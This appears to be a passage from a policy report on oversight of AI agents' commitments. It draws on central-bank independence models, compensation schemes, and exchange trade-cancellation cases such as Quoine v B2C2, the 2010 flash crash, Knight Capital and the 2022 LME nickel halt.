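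Chan and colleagues leave open when a decision should be undone, saying only that rollbacks provide flexibility. They expect businesses to resist, because an online merchant can't easily predict demand if the rate at which customers' orders are undone varies widely. Governments may have to step in if the benefits outweigh this disruption, as the United States did by giving consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card transactions. The merchant's complaint is essentially the same as the engineering firm's, since a business can price in a stable 5% chance of reversal much more easily than it can plan around a chance that might be 2% or 30%.

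### Overruling an independent official at a cost

No list of triggers will be complete, so one might let the developer overrule a holder that refuses to void a promise, but make doing so expensive. Susanne Lohmann analysed a similar arrangement for central banks in 1992. In her model, the government appoints a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and can overrule the banker at a fixed cost.

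The argument is easiest to follow with the loss function that Haubrich and Ritter use, with the sign of the shock reversed so that a positive shock is bad news. The government wants to minimise

L = (K + s − (π − πᵉ))² + aπ²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. K is how far the government would like to push output above its natural level, s is a shock that arrives after the wage agreements, and a is the weight on inflation. Once people have formed their expectations, the government's preferred inflation rate is

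π_G = (πᵉ + K + s)/(1 + a)

The banker puts a larger weight b on inflation, so she prefers a lower rate:

π_B = (πᵉ + K + s)/(1 + b)

If she sets inflation at π, overruling her would reduce the government's loss by (1 + a)(π_G − π)². The government overrules her only if that reduction is greater than the cost of overruling, c. She therefore sets inflation at her preferred rate, π_B, as long as it is within √(c/(1 + a)) of π_G. When a larger shock pushes the two rates further apart, she sets inflation exactly that distance from π_G, so the government has nothing to gain by overruling her. As Debelle and Fischer put it, the central bank responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones.

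To see why the best penalty for overruling the banker is neither zero nor infinite, let K = 1, a = 1 and b = 3. Suppose there is no shock in 90% of years, a bad shock of 6 in 5% and a favourable shock of 6 in the other 5%. If the government can overrule the banker without penalty, the banker must do what the government wants, people expect inflation of 1, and the average loss is 3.80. If overruling is impossible, people expect inflation of only 0.33, but the banker responds too little to the large shocks, and the average loss is 3.36.

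With a penalty of 0.32 for overruling the banker, the average loss falls to 3.00. In an ordinary year the government would like inflation of 0.69 and gets 0.34, but overruling her would gain it only 0.24, so it leaves her alone. After a bad shock it wants 3.69, and she sets 3.29, though she would have preferred 1.84. Expected inflation rises only slightly, to 0.38, because she rarely gives way, but the benefit in the years when she does is large because the loss grows with the square of the error.

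Geraats (2005), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, gets similar results in a model where the disagreement comes from the banker's inflation target, which the government doesn't know in advance. When the government can see the economic shocks, it leaves the banker alone if

½(τ − τ̄ − βθ)² ≤ C

where τ is the banker's target, τ̄ is the government's, βθ is the extra inflation the government wants for the sake of output, and C is the cost of overruling. The banker is therefore free within a band of √(2C) on either side of the government's preferred inflation rate. Outside the band she moves to its edge. The government never actually overrules her, though Geraats notes that it might if she were unsure of the government's preferences.

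### What this means for a developer and a holder

In an AI arrangement, the developer takes the place of Lohmann's government because it gains from breaking the promise. The third-party holder replaces the banker, and the engineering firm replaces the people who agree their wages in advance. Overruling, in Lohmann's sense, therefore happens when the holder refuses to void the promise and the developer cancels it anyway. This is different from the holder's own override of the AI agent's promise.

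The engineering firm therefore can't infer much from the fact that a developer has never overruled its holder. The holder may be independent, or it may have given way whenever it expected to be overruled. The firm would learn more from which requests the holder refused and how much the developer stood to gain from each.

A holder also has less room to compromise than a central banker, who can raise inflation a little, because a promise is usually either void or not. If the holder foresees that the developer will cancel anyway, it can void the promise itself or let the developer overrule it, but the firm loses its processors either way. The holder could give way "just enough" only if its mandate allowed smaller steps, such as delaying delivery by a week or releasing the developer from a quarter of the capacity.

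The analogy is weakest on what counts as an extreme case. Lohmann's government cares about the same things as society, so when it badly wants to overrule the banker, there is probably a good reason. A developer might badly want to cancel a sale because someone else has offered twice the price. It might also have little to gain from cancelling a sale to someone planning a cyberattack, if the victims are strangers. A cost of overruling limits it to the cases that matter most to the developer, which may not be the ones that matter most to the public.

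Mihov and Sibert also question Lohmann's original model. They accept that her arrangement beats both a banker who shares society's preferences and a more conservative banker whom nobody can overrule, but only if the government can choose exactly how conservative the banker is and exactly how much it loses by overruling the banker, which they find implausible. The public must also believe that the government will intervene in extraordinary times and hold back in normal ones. Real override clauses are vague. The UK Treasury, for example, may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". People are unlikely to agree on what those are, so an opportunistic government could invoke the clause in a fairly ordinary year.

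The committee they favour instead produces similar behaviour. Its two members serve overlapping terms. "Hawks" always vote for zero inflation, while "doves" want to respond to shocks but gain from being mistaken for hawks early in their terms. A new dove therefore tends to vote for zero inflation unless the shock is large. A panel of override holders with staggered terms might similarly refuse most requests but agree in a serious emergency, provided its members care about a reputation for strictness.

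Secrecy could also protect a holder. Geraats finds that a government hesitates to overrule a central bank when it can't see the economic information behind the bank's decision, because overruling the bank might be a mistake. She thinks this helped the US Federal Reserve avoid interference from Congress from 1979, while it was bringing inflation down. Uncertainty about the banker's preferences, though, makes interference more likely in her model. By analogy, a holder might publish its standards in detail but keep some of the evidence in each case from the developer. But the developer could reasonably object to a ruling based on evidence it hasn't seen, and the engineering firm would find such a ruling harder to trust.

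### Limiting the holder's own judgement

Lohmann's model allows the most flexibility in extreme cases, but other work suggests that an official's freedom should end there. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) considers a monetary authority that shares society's aims and has private information about the economy, but is still tempted to create surprise inflation. If it has complete freedom, it can claim every year that conditions justify a stimulus, and nobody can prove otherwise.

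In their main example, the loss in each period is

½[(U + x − μ)² + (μ − θ)²]

where μ is inflation, x is the wage growth that people agreed to because they expected that much inflation, and U is the natural rate of unemployment. θ is the authority's private information, and a higher θ means that higher inflation does less harm. After wages are set, the authority prefers to set μ at (U + x + θ)/2. If it could commit itself in advance and everyone could see θ, the best policy would be θ/2. So its private information is useful, but without limits it inflates by U on average.

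Under a fairly general condition on how θ varies, the best solution is a cap on inflation. The authority may choose any rate up to the cap. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from −8 to 8, and U is 3. The average loss is 14.3 if the authority has complete freedom and 15.2 if it must always choose zero. The best cap is 2, which reduces the average loss to 12.0 and binds half of the time. If U rises to 8, the temptation is so strong that the best cap is zero, and it always binds. In the published version, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) conclude that the optimal degree of discretion shrinks, possibly to none, as time inconsistency becomes more severe relative to the importance of private information.

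This last result depends on the model. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara find that having no discretion is not a long-run outcome in their setting (*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*).

The two approaches disagree about extreme cases mainly because they make different assumptions about who can observe the shock. In Lohmann's model, the government can see how large it is. In the model of Athey and colleagues, only the authority can, and it would be most tempted to falsely report the states in which it would like the most inflation. This suggests letting the holder void a promise completely when it can show others evidence of an emergency, and limiting what it can do when only it can see the evidence.

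One such limit could be a ceiling on how much of a promise the holder may cancel on its own judgement. Suppose the holder voids the firm's whole deal in the 5% of cases with a provable emergency, and otherwise may cancel at most a quarter of the capacity. If revenue falls in proportion, the firm still breaks even when the holder cancels that quarter in 60% of deals. The ceiling protects the firm from a holder that is far too generous to the developer. But the ceiling would be dangerous if a real emergency couldn't be proved and was so serious that cancelling a quarter of the deal wouldn't help.

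### Compensation when a promise ends

In Lohmann's model, the cost of overruling the banker is a pure loss to the government. A developer's cost could go to the counterparty instead. Suppose the engineering firm receives R thousand pounds whenever its promise is voided. It breaks even when the chance of voiding is

20/(100 − R)

Without compensation, the firm will go ahead only if the chance of voiding is at most 20%. If the compensation, R, is 50, that limit rises to 40%. The chance of voiding is 0.05 + 0.70k, where k is the share of the profitable cases in which the holder gives way to the developer, so the highest k the firm will accept rises from about 21% to 50%. If R is about 73, the firm will go ahead even if the holder gives way every time. If R is 80, the firm gets back everything it spent, so it can't lose money whatever the holder does.

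So compensation partly substitutes for independence, and it works even better if the developer pays. As in the earlier example about dismissing the holder, suppose that when voiding is profitable, the developer's gain is equally likely to be anything up to £50,000. If the developer must pay the firm £33,000 each time, voiding is worthwhile in only about a third of those cases. Even with a holder that always gives way, the chance of voiding is then about 29%, just under the almost 30% that the firm can tolerate with that compensation. If an insurer pays instead, the developer has no reason to avoid voiding, and the firm needs the full £73,000.

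But even with compensation, the third party still needs to be independent. A payment to the engineering firm does nothing for the victims of a cyberattack that the holder should have stopped. Compensation does give the firm less reason to bribe the holder to leave a dangerous commitment in place. Once the firm has spent its £80,000, voiding costs it £100,000 in revenue without compensation, but only £50,000 if half of that is covered. Some losses can't be repaired at all. For physical harm caused by an agent operating a robot, for example, Chan and colleagues would rather prevent the action or pay compensation than rely on undoing it.

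### Who pays, and for what

Whoever caused the problem should bear the cost of voiding the commitment. If the developer's agent sold the same processors twice, the developer pays. If the firm's agent jailbroke the developer's, the firm gets nothing and forfeits its deposit. If the developer always had to pay, a developer that discovered its customer was planning a cyberattack would have to pay the attacker £50,000 to get out of the deal, and might keep quiet instead.

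This gives the holder another decision that is worth corrupting. If compensation is £50,000, the developer saves that amount when the holder blames the firm. The holder could be scrupulous about when to void promises and still favour the developer by finding fault with its customers. The mandate should therefore define fault as carefully as it defines the triggers, and the developer should have to prove that the firm was at fault.

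Sometimes nobody is at fault, for instance when software that both agents use turns out to have a flaw. A shared fund could pay in these cases. Chan and colleagues worry about moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the cost of their mistakes. If rollbacks are easy to get, developers have less reason to build good oversight into their agents, and users have less reason to watch them. They suggest borrowing from insurance and offering rollbacks only to users who pay premiums, deductibles or co-payments. They also ask whether access could depend on how reliable an agent is, which would give developers a reason to improve it.

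The counterparty may become careless too if its compensation is high. Suppose the engineering firm could spend £1,000 to check the agent's offer for obvious errors, such as a double booking, and that this would cut the chance of an emergency from 5% to 2.5%. The check is worth £2,500 to the firm without compensation and £1,250 with compensation of £50,000. Above £60,000, the check is worth less than it costs, so the firm skips it. At £100,000, the firm earns the same whether or not it gets the processors, so it has no reason to care about errors. A payment of £50,000 seems a reasonable compromise, because the firm can then tolerate a holder that gives way half of the time, and the firm still has a good reason to be careful.

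Someone other than the developer has to hold the compensation money, because the developer could break a promise to pay it. The developer could pay the money in advance to an escrow company, which would keep it until the deal ends. It could also use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that transfers money automatically when certain conditions are met. Chan and colleagues note that the other agent can check such a contract for itself, but that it works badly when payment depends on facts about the physical world. But the third party's ruling can be a digital message, so the program could pay the firm as soon as the third party voids the promise, without a second decision that someone might delay.

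Deposits are expensive when an agent makes many deals. A thousand open promises with £50,000 behind each would tie up £50 million. If the holder voids 5% of them, the payments come to only £2.5 million, so the developer might prefer a much smaller pool that covers all of its deals. But those deals all depend on the same agent. If a fault in the agent forces the holder to void several hundred promises in one afternoon, the pool will run out when the counterparties most need it.

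## What has happened when outside bodies could undo deals made by machines?

The closest precedent for letting an outsider void an AI agent's commitments comes from exchanges, which have had to decide what to do when a faulty program makes thousands of trades in one morning. An exchange matches buyers with sellers but usually isn't a party to the trade, so when it cancels one, it acts much as an independent third party would. The comparison is inexact because most of the programs in these cases followed fixed instructions, and some of the exchanges stood to lose a lot from the trades they cancelled.

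### An exchange with no right to cancel

The best-documented dispute is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it automatically. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell that Quoine's customers relied on. It stopped placing new offers, and the alert that should have warned the staff was off.

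By 19 April so few offers were left that Quoine's system wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. To repay the loans, the system automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. B2C2's program had too few offers to calculate a price, and had fallen back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,092 bitcoin. One of the two customers owned only about 13.5 bitcoin.

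Quoine's chief technical officer cancelled the trades the next day, with strong encouragement from one of the customers. But under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine replied that this term bound only its users, and that a risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". It had posted that statement four weeks before the trades.

All five judges agreed that the risk statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had put it on the website without telling users that their terms had changed. They also agreed that "irreversible" applied to Quoine. The four judges in the majority added that the statement wouldn't have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices the exchange's system had got wrong, and here both programs had produced the prices they were designed to produce. The majority did not think Quoine could run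 a "reasonableness" check on other people's deals and cancel the ones that failed.

Quoine was outside the trades but not neutral. It had caused the fault, lent the ether, and accounted for about 98% of market-making on the exchange. If the trades stood, two customers would owe thousands of bitcoin that they didn't have, and they might blame Quoine or leave it with the loss. The court didn't have to decide whether any of this had influenced the cancellation, because Quoine had no contractual power to cancel the trades.

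### Whose mistake counts when two programs trade?

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. These rules assume that somebody on each side knows what is being agreed, but two programs made these contracts in the middle of the night, and no human knew about them until morning.

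The majority looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output), so its behaviour could be traced back to the programmer's choices. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he wrote the program to take advantage of that. They would also count anything he or the program's operator learned later, up to the moment of the trade. A company that notices the other side's error and leaves its program running to profit from it would therefore get no protection.

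Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of the program. It needed a price to work from when the exchange supplied no data, and he wanted that price to protect the company if something very unusual happened. He began with a very high number, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge found that he thought trades at this price unlikely and had not set it to catch other people's errors, and the appeal judges accepted this. They also held that the customers had wrongly assumed Quoine's exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

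B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much since the trades that he thought doing so would cause Quoine substantial hardship. He left B2C2 to claim damages instead.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that Quoine had no contractual right to cancel the trades, but he would have let it undo them for mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. The answer seemed obvious to him, because Boonen had sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6.15 the next morning. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction. The majority thought the email showed only what Boonen believed after the trades, which was too late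 to matter.

Mance's approach can hurt anyone who relies on a trade after making it. B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have let a court refuse to undo a deal if undoing it harmed an innocent third party, but nobody in the case argued that it had.

The majority's test would be difficult to apply to a modern AI agent. If an agent built on a language model offers processor time at a hundredth of the normal price, there may be no line of code that set the price and no programmer who considered it. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. Mance's test would be easier to apply because it depends on the circumstances, not on what anyone intended when writing the program, but it leaves more to a judge's view of what is reasonable. The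 parties could avoid both tests by agreeing beforehand on who may void a deal and when. The majority noted that the traders had not bargained for any right to review or invalidate the deals their programs made.

### A threshold chosen after the crash

In October 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, approved a common standard for when stock exchanges could cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. The SEC (2009) hoped this would reduce uncertainty about how different exchanges would treat such trades. Finextra's *SEC approves new rules to deal with erroneous trades* reported that an exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last sale by more than 10% for shares under $25, 5% for shares between $25 and $50, or 3% for more expensive shares.

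During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, SEC chair Mary Schapiro told Congress that one share opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again (Schapiro, 2010). She thought the likely cause of such prices was "stub quotes", which are placeholder offers that traders post without expecting anyone to accept them. They resemble B2C2's fallback price, which Boonen also thought unlikely to result in a trade.

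After the market closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. at a price at least 60% above or below the last price before 2.40. Schapiro initially counted 286 affected securities. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were cancelled, according to the later official report cited in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and many more trades at very low prices were not cancelled.

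The exchanges were entitled to do this. The 2009 rule set minimum thresholds for cancelling trades but let the exchanges choose higher ones. When an event affected five or more securities, the minimum was 10%, whatever the share price. For a share that had been trading at $40, they could therefore have cancelled sales at $36 or less, but they drew the line at $16. Someone who had sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while someone who had sold at $16.10 lost almost $24 a share. Any threshold treats people just on either side of it differently. The problem was that nobody deciding whether to trade at 2.45 could have known where this one would be.

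This uncertainty affects buyers, whom a market most needs in a crash. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and sold them a few minutes later at $30, for a profit of $15,000. The exchanges then cancelled the purchase, because its price was more than 60% below the earlier one, but let the sale stand. The trader now owed someone 1,000 shares and had to buy them at $40, turning the profit into a loss of $10,000. Both trades would have stood if the trader had offered $16.50, but traders who didn't know the threshold had good reason to stop buying. According to the official report, in a summary reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), uncertainty about when exchanges will break trades can affect traders' strategies.

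Choosing the threshold after the trades also invites suspicion. *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"*, a post on the investor's blog Practical Stock Investing, pointed out that the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, represented the brokers. It said people would naturally suspect them of mostly cancelling trades on which brokers had lost money, whether or not this was true. The blog had no evidence that it was, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the exchanges could already see who would gain when they chose the threshold.

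### Taking the choice away from the exchanges

The SEC responded mainly by reducing the exchanges' discretion. It concluded in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) that the process on 6 May had not been clear or transparent enough, and approved fixed thresholds instead. If an event affected 20 or more securities within five minutes, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. For five to 19 securities, the threshold was 10%. For fewer than five, the old thresholds of 10%, 5% and 3% remained, and only in these cases could the exchanges still weigh other factors, such as recent news about the company.

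The exchanges could also no longer depart from the thresholds because of "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances". They could still do so if their own systems malfunctioned, but not if a trader's did. They generally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting an error. In a statement quoted by JD Supra, Schapiro argued that clear standards would help traders manage their risks by letting them know in advance which trades would be cancelled.

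Some investors thought the new rules still left too much uncertainty. The asset manager BlackRock and a trading firm called CSS pointed out that the exchanges could sometimes choose the reference price from which they measured the 30%. With a reference price of $40, a sale at $27 is 32.5% lower and the exchange cancels it, but with a reference price of $36, the same sale is only 25% lower and stands. BATS, one of the exchanges, replied that the last sale was sometimes the wrong reference price, and conceded that the rules didn't provide complete certainty. Newedge, a broker, wanted price ranges within which exchanges would never cancel a trade. The investment firm Wellington preferred to block bad orders before they went through, and to cancel trades only in extraordinary circumstances.

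Knight Capital, a large trading firm, was among those that objected to fixed thresholds. Its general counsel had told regulators in June 2010 that the lack of clear guidelines added to the confusion on 6 May. But in July he wrote to the SEC in favour of a "principles-based approach" instead of numerical thresholds, particularly for rarely traded shares and for sudden news about a business.

### Knight Capital pays for its own error

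Two years later Knight made the kind of error these rules were written for. It had left a defective function in its order-routing software since 2005, and in July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, so some orders triggered the old function. The router then failed to register when it had filled an order. On 1 August, according to the SEC, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reported that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and ended up with billions of dollars' worth that it didn't want.

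IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market* reports that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the about 148 stocks involved. Because so many stocks were affected at once, the threshold for cancelling trades rose to a 30% price move. Wizzard Software, which rose from $3.50 to above $14, far exceeded that, but Harley-Davidson, which fell by about 12%, fell well short of it. If Knight's software had disrupted only Harley-Davidson, the threshold would probably have been 5%, and Knight might have got out of the worst trades.

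Knight sold the shares it had bought by accident and announced a $440 million loss. Popper (2012) reported that the loss threatened the firm's stability. Knight later raised the figure to $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The SEC also fined the firm $12 million for inadequate risk controls.

CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes Schapiro as saying afterwards that clearly defined rules had guided the exchanges and given the market certainty. Her agency had approved those rules, so she was not a disinterested judge of them. But they do seem to have removed the temptation to rescue Knight, which handled orders for many large brokers. An exchange with open discretion would have had to choose between letting a big customer fail and taking profits away from everyone who had traded with it in good faith. The thresholds settled this before anyone knew that the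 customer would be Knight.

A similar rule for AI agents would make developers pay for ordinary malfunctions in their own agents, which would protect counterparties and give developers a strong reason to test their software. But a single fault could then ruin a developer. A rule based only on prices could also leave a dangerous commitment in place. This wasn't a problem in Knight's case because, although the error was expensive, nobody outside the market needed protection from the trades themselves.

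### The cancelled nickel trades

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had much wider discretion when it cancelled a morning's trading in nickel in March 2022. People as well as programs made these trades, so the case shows more about how traders react when an outside body uses a broad power to cancel than about machines. Nickel's price had been rising since Russia invaded Ukraine, and in the early hours of 8 March it more than doubled, to over $100,000 a tonne. Companies that had bet on a lower price faced enormous losses. The largest was Tsingshan, a Chinese metal producer. The LME suspended trading shortly after 8 a.m. and around noon announced it would cancel every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

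The LME's rules allowed it to cancel trades when it considered this appropriate. It argued that the market had become disorderly and that prices no longer reflected the real supply of nickel. If the trades had stood, its clearing house, which guarantees trades between members, would have had to demand billions of dollars in extra collateral that day. The LME feared that several members would default.

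Traders who had sold at the high prices lost their profits, and many were furious. The head of AQR, an American hedge fund, publicly accused the exchange of protecting its cronies. The LME did have a stake in the outcome, because Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing owned both the LME and the clearing house, and a wave of defaults could have cost the clearing house money. This doesn't show that the LME acted for its own benefit, since the defaults would also have harmed its members and perhaps other metal markets. But the traders had no easy way to tell whether it had, because an honest exchange would also have had reason to make the same decision.

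Two trading firms, Elliott Associates and Jane Street, together sued for about $472 million. The High Court ruled for the LME in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in October 2024. The judges held that the rules gave the LME the power to cancel, that it had used the power lawfully, and that it did not have to consult the traders first. They did not decide whether they would have made the same choice.

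In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, fined the LME £9.2 million for poor controls before the suspension. Only fairly junior staff were on duty overnight, and they switched off limits that blocked orders far from the recent price, which sped up the price rise. The fine was for these failures, not for cancelling the trades. But the LME had contributed to the disorder it later gave as its reason for cancelling, much as Quoine had contributed to the prices it found abnormal.

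Nickel trading on the LME fell sharply afterwards and took more than a year to recover. Distrust probably caused some of the fall, but the LME also closed the nickel market during Asian hours for about a year, and volatile prices made trading more expensive. The fall in volume is therefore not a direct measure of lost trust. The LME also introduced daily price limits, which prevent extreme trades and so reduce the need for cancellations.

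### What went with acceptance

| Case | Rule beforehand | Holder's possible stake | Time taken | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoine, 2017 | No right to cancel | Lender, main market-maker and source of the fault | Next day | Courts found a breach of contract |
| US exchanges, 2010 | Minimum thresholds, with free choice above them | Losses of member brokers | After that day's close | Confusion, then fixed thresholds |
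| US exchanges and Knight, 2012 | Fixed thresholds | Keeping a large customer | Same day | Knight bore most of the loss |
| LME, 2022 | Broad discretion | Clearing house exposed to defaults | Same day | Courts upheld it, but many traders objected |

Having a rule in advance seems to have mattered most, but its precision mattered too. Two courts accepted the LME's use of its broad power, but the traders who lost money did not. The US exchanges also had a valid rule in 2010, but it still caused confusion because traders couldn't tell from it which trades would be cancelled. Knight's was the only case in which a trader could have worked out the likely result while the trades were still happening. This fits the argument for fixed triggers, which make a holder's decisions easier to predict and check.

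A possible stake in the outcome didn't make a cancellation unlawful in any of these cases, but it made discretionary cancellations harder to trust. The exchanges had some reason to rescue Knight, but this caused little trouble because the thresholds left them little room to do so. A developer choosing a third party to hold the voiding power may therefore be able to accept a slightly less independent one if its mandate is very precise. If the mandate is vague, counterparties will look much more closely at what the holder stands to gain. Arbitrators face a similar problem when one of the parties is a regular customer.

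All four decisions came within about a day, so we can learn little from them about whether people accept faster decisions more readily. Fast decisions are still desirable because people keep relying on a deal until someone voids it. B2C2 had resold much of its bitcoin within hours. If the engineering firm spends its £80,000 evenly over four weeks, voiding the promise after one day wastes less than £3,000, while voiding it after three weeks wastes £60,000. A time limit like the exchanges' 30 minutes would protect the firm from late cancellations. But the limit would have to start when the problem is discovered, and a holder could then pretend to have discovered it recently.

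Giving reasons and allowing appeals was of limited help. The LME explained its decision and defended it in open court, but the final ruling came two and a half years after the trades, long after traders had made up their minds. B2C2 waited almost three years for its appeal judgment. The prospect of losing in court presumably still discourages a holder from acting as Quoine did, but courts are too slow to reassure a counterparty that has to decide this week whether to rely on a promise.

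These conclusions rest on four episodes that are famous because something went badly wrong. Exchanges routinely cancel erroneous trades, and undisputed cases rarely attract attention, so this selection probably makes cancellation look more controversial than it usually is. The episodes also differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered. Knight's case may have caused less of an outcry because it had the most precise rule, because few trades were cancelled, or because one party was plainly at fault.

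Exchanges can also measure how abnormal a trade is by comparing it with the public market price of the shares or metal, which most third-party holders could not do. An AI agent's promise to delete a company's data, or to deliver specialised work in July, has no such price, so the holder would need other evidence that something had gone wrong. Its decisions would probably resemble the judgement calls of 2010 and 2022 more than the calculation that settled most of Knight's trades.

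## What do central banks show about independence that people believe?

Cancelled trades show how people react to a single reversal by an outside body, whereas central banks show what happens when such a body holds a power for decades and the government that gave it up often wants it back. The evidence is much better than for exchanges because researchers have compared central banks across more than a hundred countries. But most of it concerns inflation, which is only an indirect sign of whether people believed the bank.

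### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

Economists argue for independent central banks mainly because governments are tempted to create surprise inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem of time inconsistency in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon applied it to inflation in 1983. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed the "conservative" central banker that Lohmann later used in her model.

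Rogoff assumed that the banker, once appointed, decides alone. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, drop that assumption. In their version, average inflation is

χθũ / (1 + γε)

where ũ is the natural rate of unemployment, θ measures how strongly surprise inflation reduces unemployment, and χ is the weight society puts on unemployment compared with inflation. The banker's extra dislike of inflation is ε. Her independence is γ, which runs from 0, where the government in effect sets policy, to 1, where she does.

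Suppose χ and θ are both 1 and natural unemployment is 5%. A government that sets policy itself produces inflation of 5%. A fully independent banker with a strictness, ε, of 3 reduces inflation to 1.25%, but she lets 80% of any productivity shock pass into unemployment, compared with 50% under the government. If she is only half independent, inflation is 2%. Appointing someone twice as strict, with an ε of 6, would bring it back to 1.25%, because only the product of independence and strictness matters.

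By analogy, a developer could make up for a weak guarantee of independence by choosing a holder known to refuse almost everything. But the formula treats independence as fixed, and a government has more to gain from removing a strict banker than a lenient one. A strict appointee therefore probably needs more protection against dismissal.

### Six parts of independence

An outsider can't observe γ, but can check the rules that are supposed to produce it.

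| Part | What to check | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Whether anyone besides the government must agree | The US president nominates Federal Reserve governors and the Senate confirms them |
| Length of term | Whether it outlasts the politicians who made the appointment | Federal Reserve governors have 14-year staggered terms |
| Removal | The permitted grounds, and who reviews them | A US president may remove a governor only "for cause" |
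| Budget | Whether the government can cut it | The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income |
| Goals and means | Who sets the aim and who chooses how to reach it | The UK government sets an inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates |
| Instruction | Whether the government may give orders | The EU treaty forbids the European Central Bank to take them |

One weak protection can undermine the others. A 14-year term gives a central banker little independence if the government can dismiss them at any time. Staggered terms also limit a president's appointments less than intended. The Federal Reserve has seven governors, and one term ends every two years, so a president would fill two seats in a four-year term if every governor served in full. But governors often leave early, and presidents have usually filled more.

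The strongest protection against removal gives the decision to a body the government does not control. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority suspended the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, whom it suspected of taking bribes. Under EU law he could appeal to the European Court of Justice, which annulled the suspension in 2019 because Latvia had not given the court enough evidence of misconduct. In December 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery, and he appealed. Rules that stop a government from removing an official over invented misconduct can also keep in office an official who may have committed it.

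### Legal and actual independence

In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 questions. In their best-known index, limits on lending to the government get 50% of the weight and rules about the governor get 20%. The grounds for dismissing the governor get only 5%, so a country can score well even if its president can dismiss the governor at will.

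Industrial countries with higher scores for legal central bank independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal score explained almost none of the variation in inflation, but the turnover of governors helped explain it. Argentina replaced its governor 0.93 times a year, or about every 13 months. A rate above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 a year may be a warning sign, because the governor then typically serves no longer than the government. A low rate is less informative, since a governor who always obeys the government can also stay for decades.

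Turnover isn't a clean measure of interference either, because high inflation gets governors dismissed. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found signs that inflation and turnover each make the other more likely. In a 2000 study of 82 developing countries during the 1980s, Jakob de Haan and Willem Kooi found that the link between turnover and inflation depended on the countries with very high inflation. Turnover therefore seems better at identifying the worst cases than at ranking the ordinary ones.

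Turkey's law let the central bank choose its own instruments, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, after just over four months in office and two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate to 19%. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. Ağbal's successor began cutting rates that September, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. World energy prices contributed, but most economists blame the rate cuts for much of the inflation.

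### Does independence cause low inflation?

The best-known evidence that independence works is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's 1993 comparison of 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. They rated each central bank's independence from 1 to 4, with 4 the most independent. Germany and Switzerland, both rated 4, had average inflation of 3.0% and 3.2%, while New Zealand, rated 1, had 7.6%, and Spain, rated 1.5, had 8.5%. Independence showed no relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation appeared to come without slower growth or higher unemployment.

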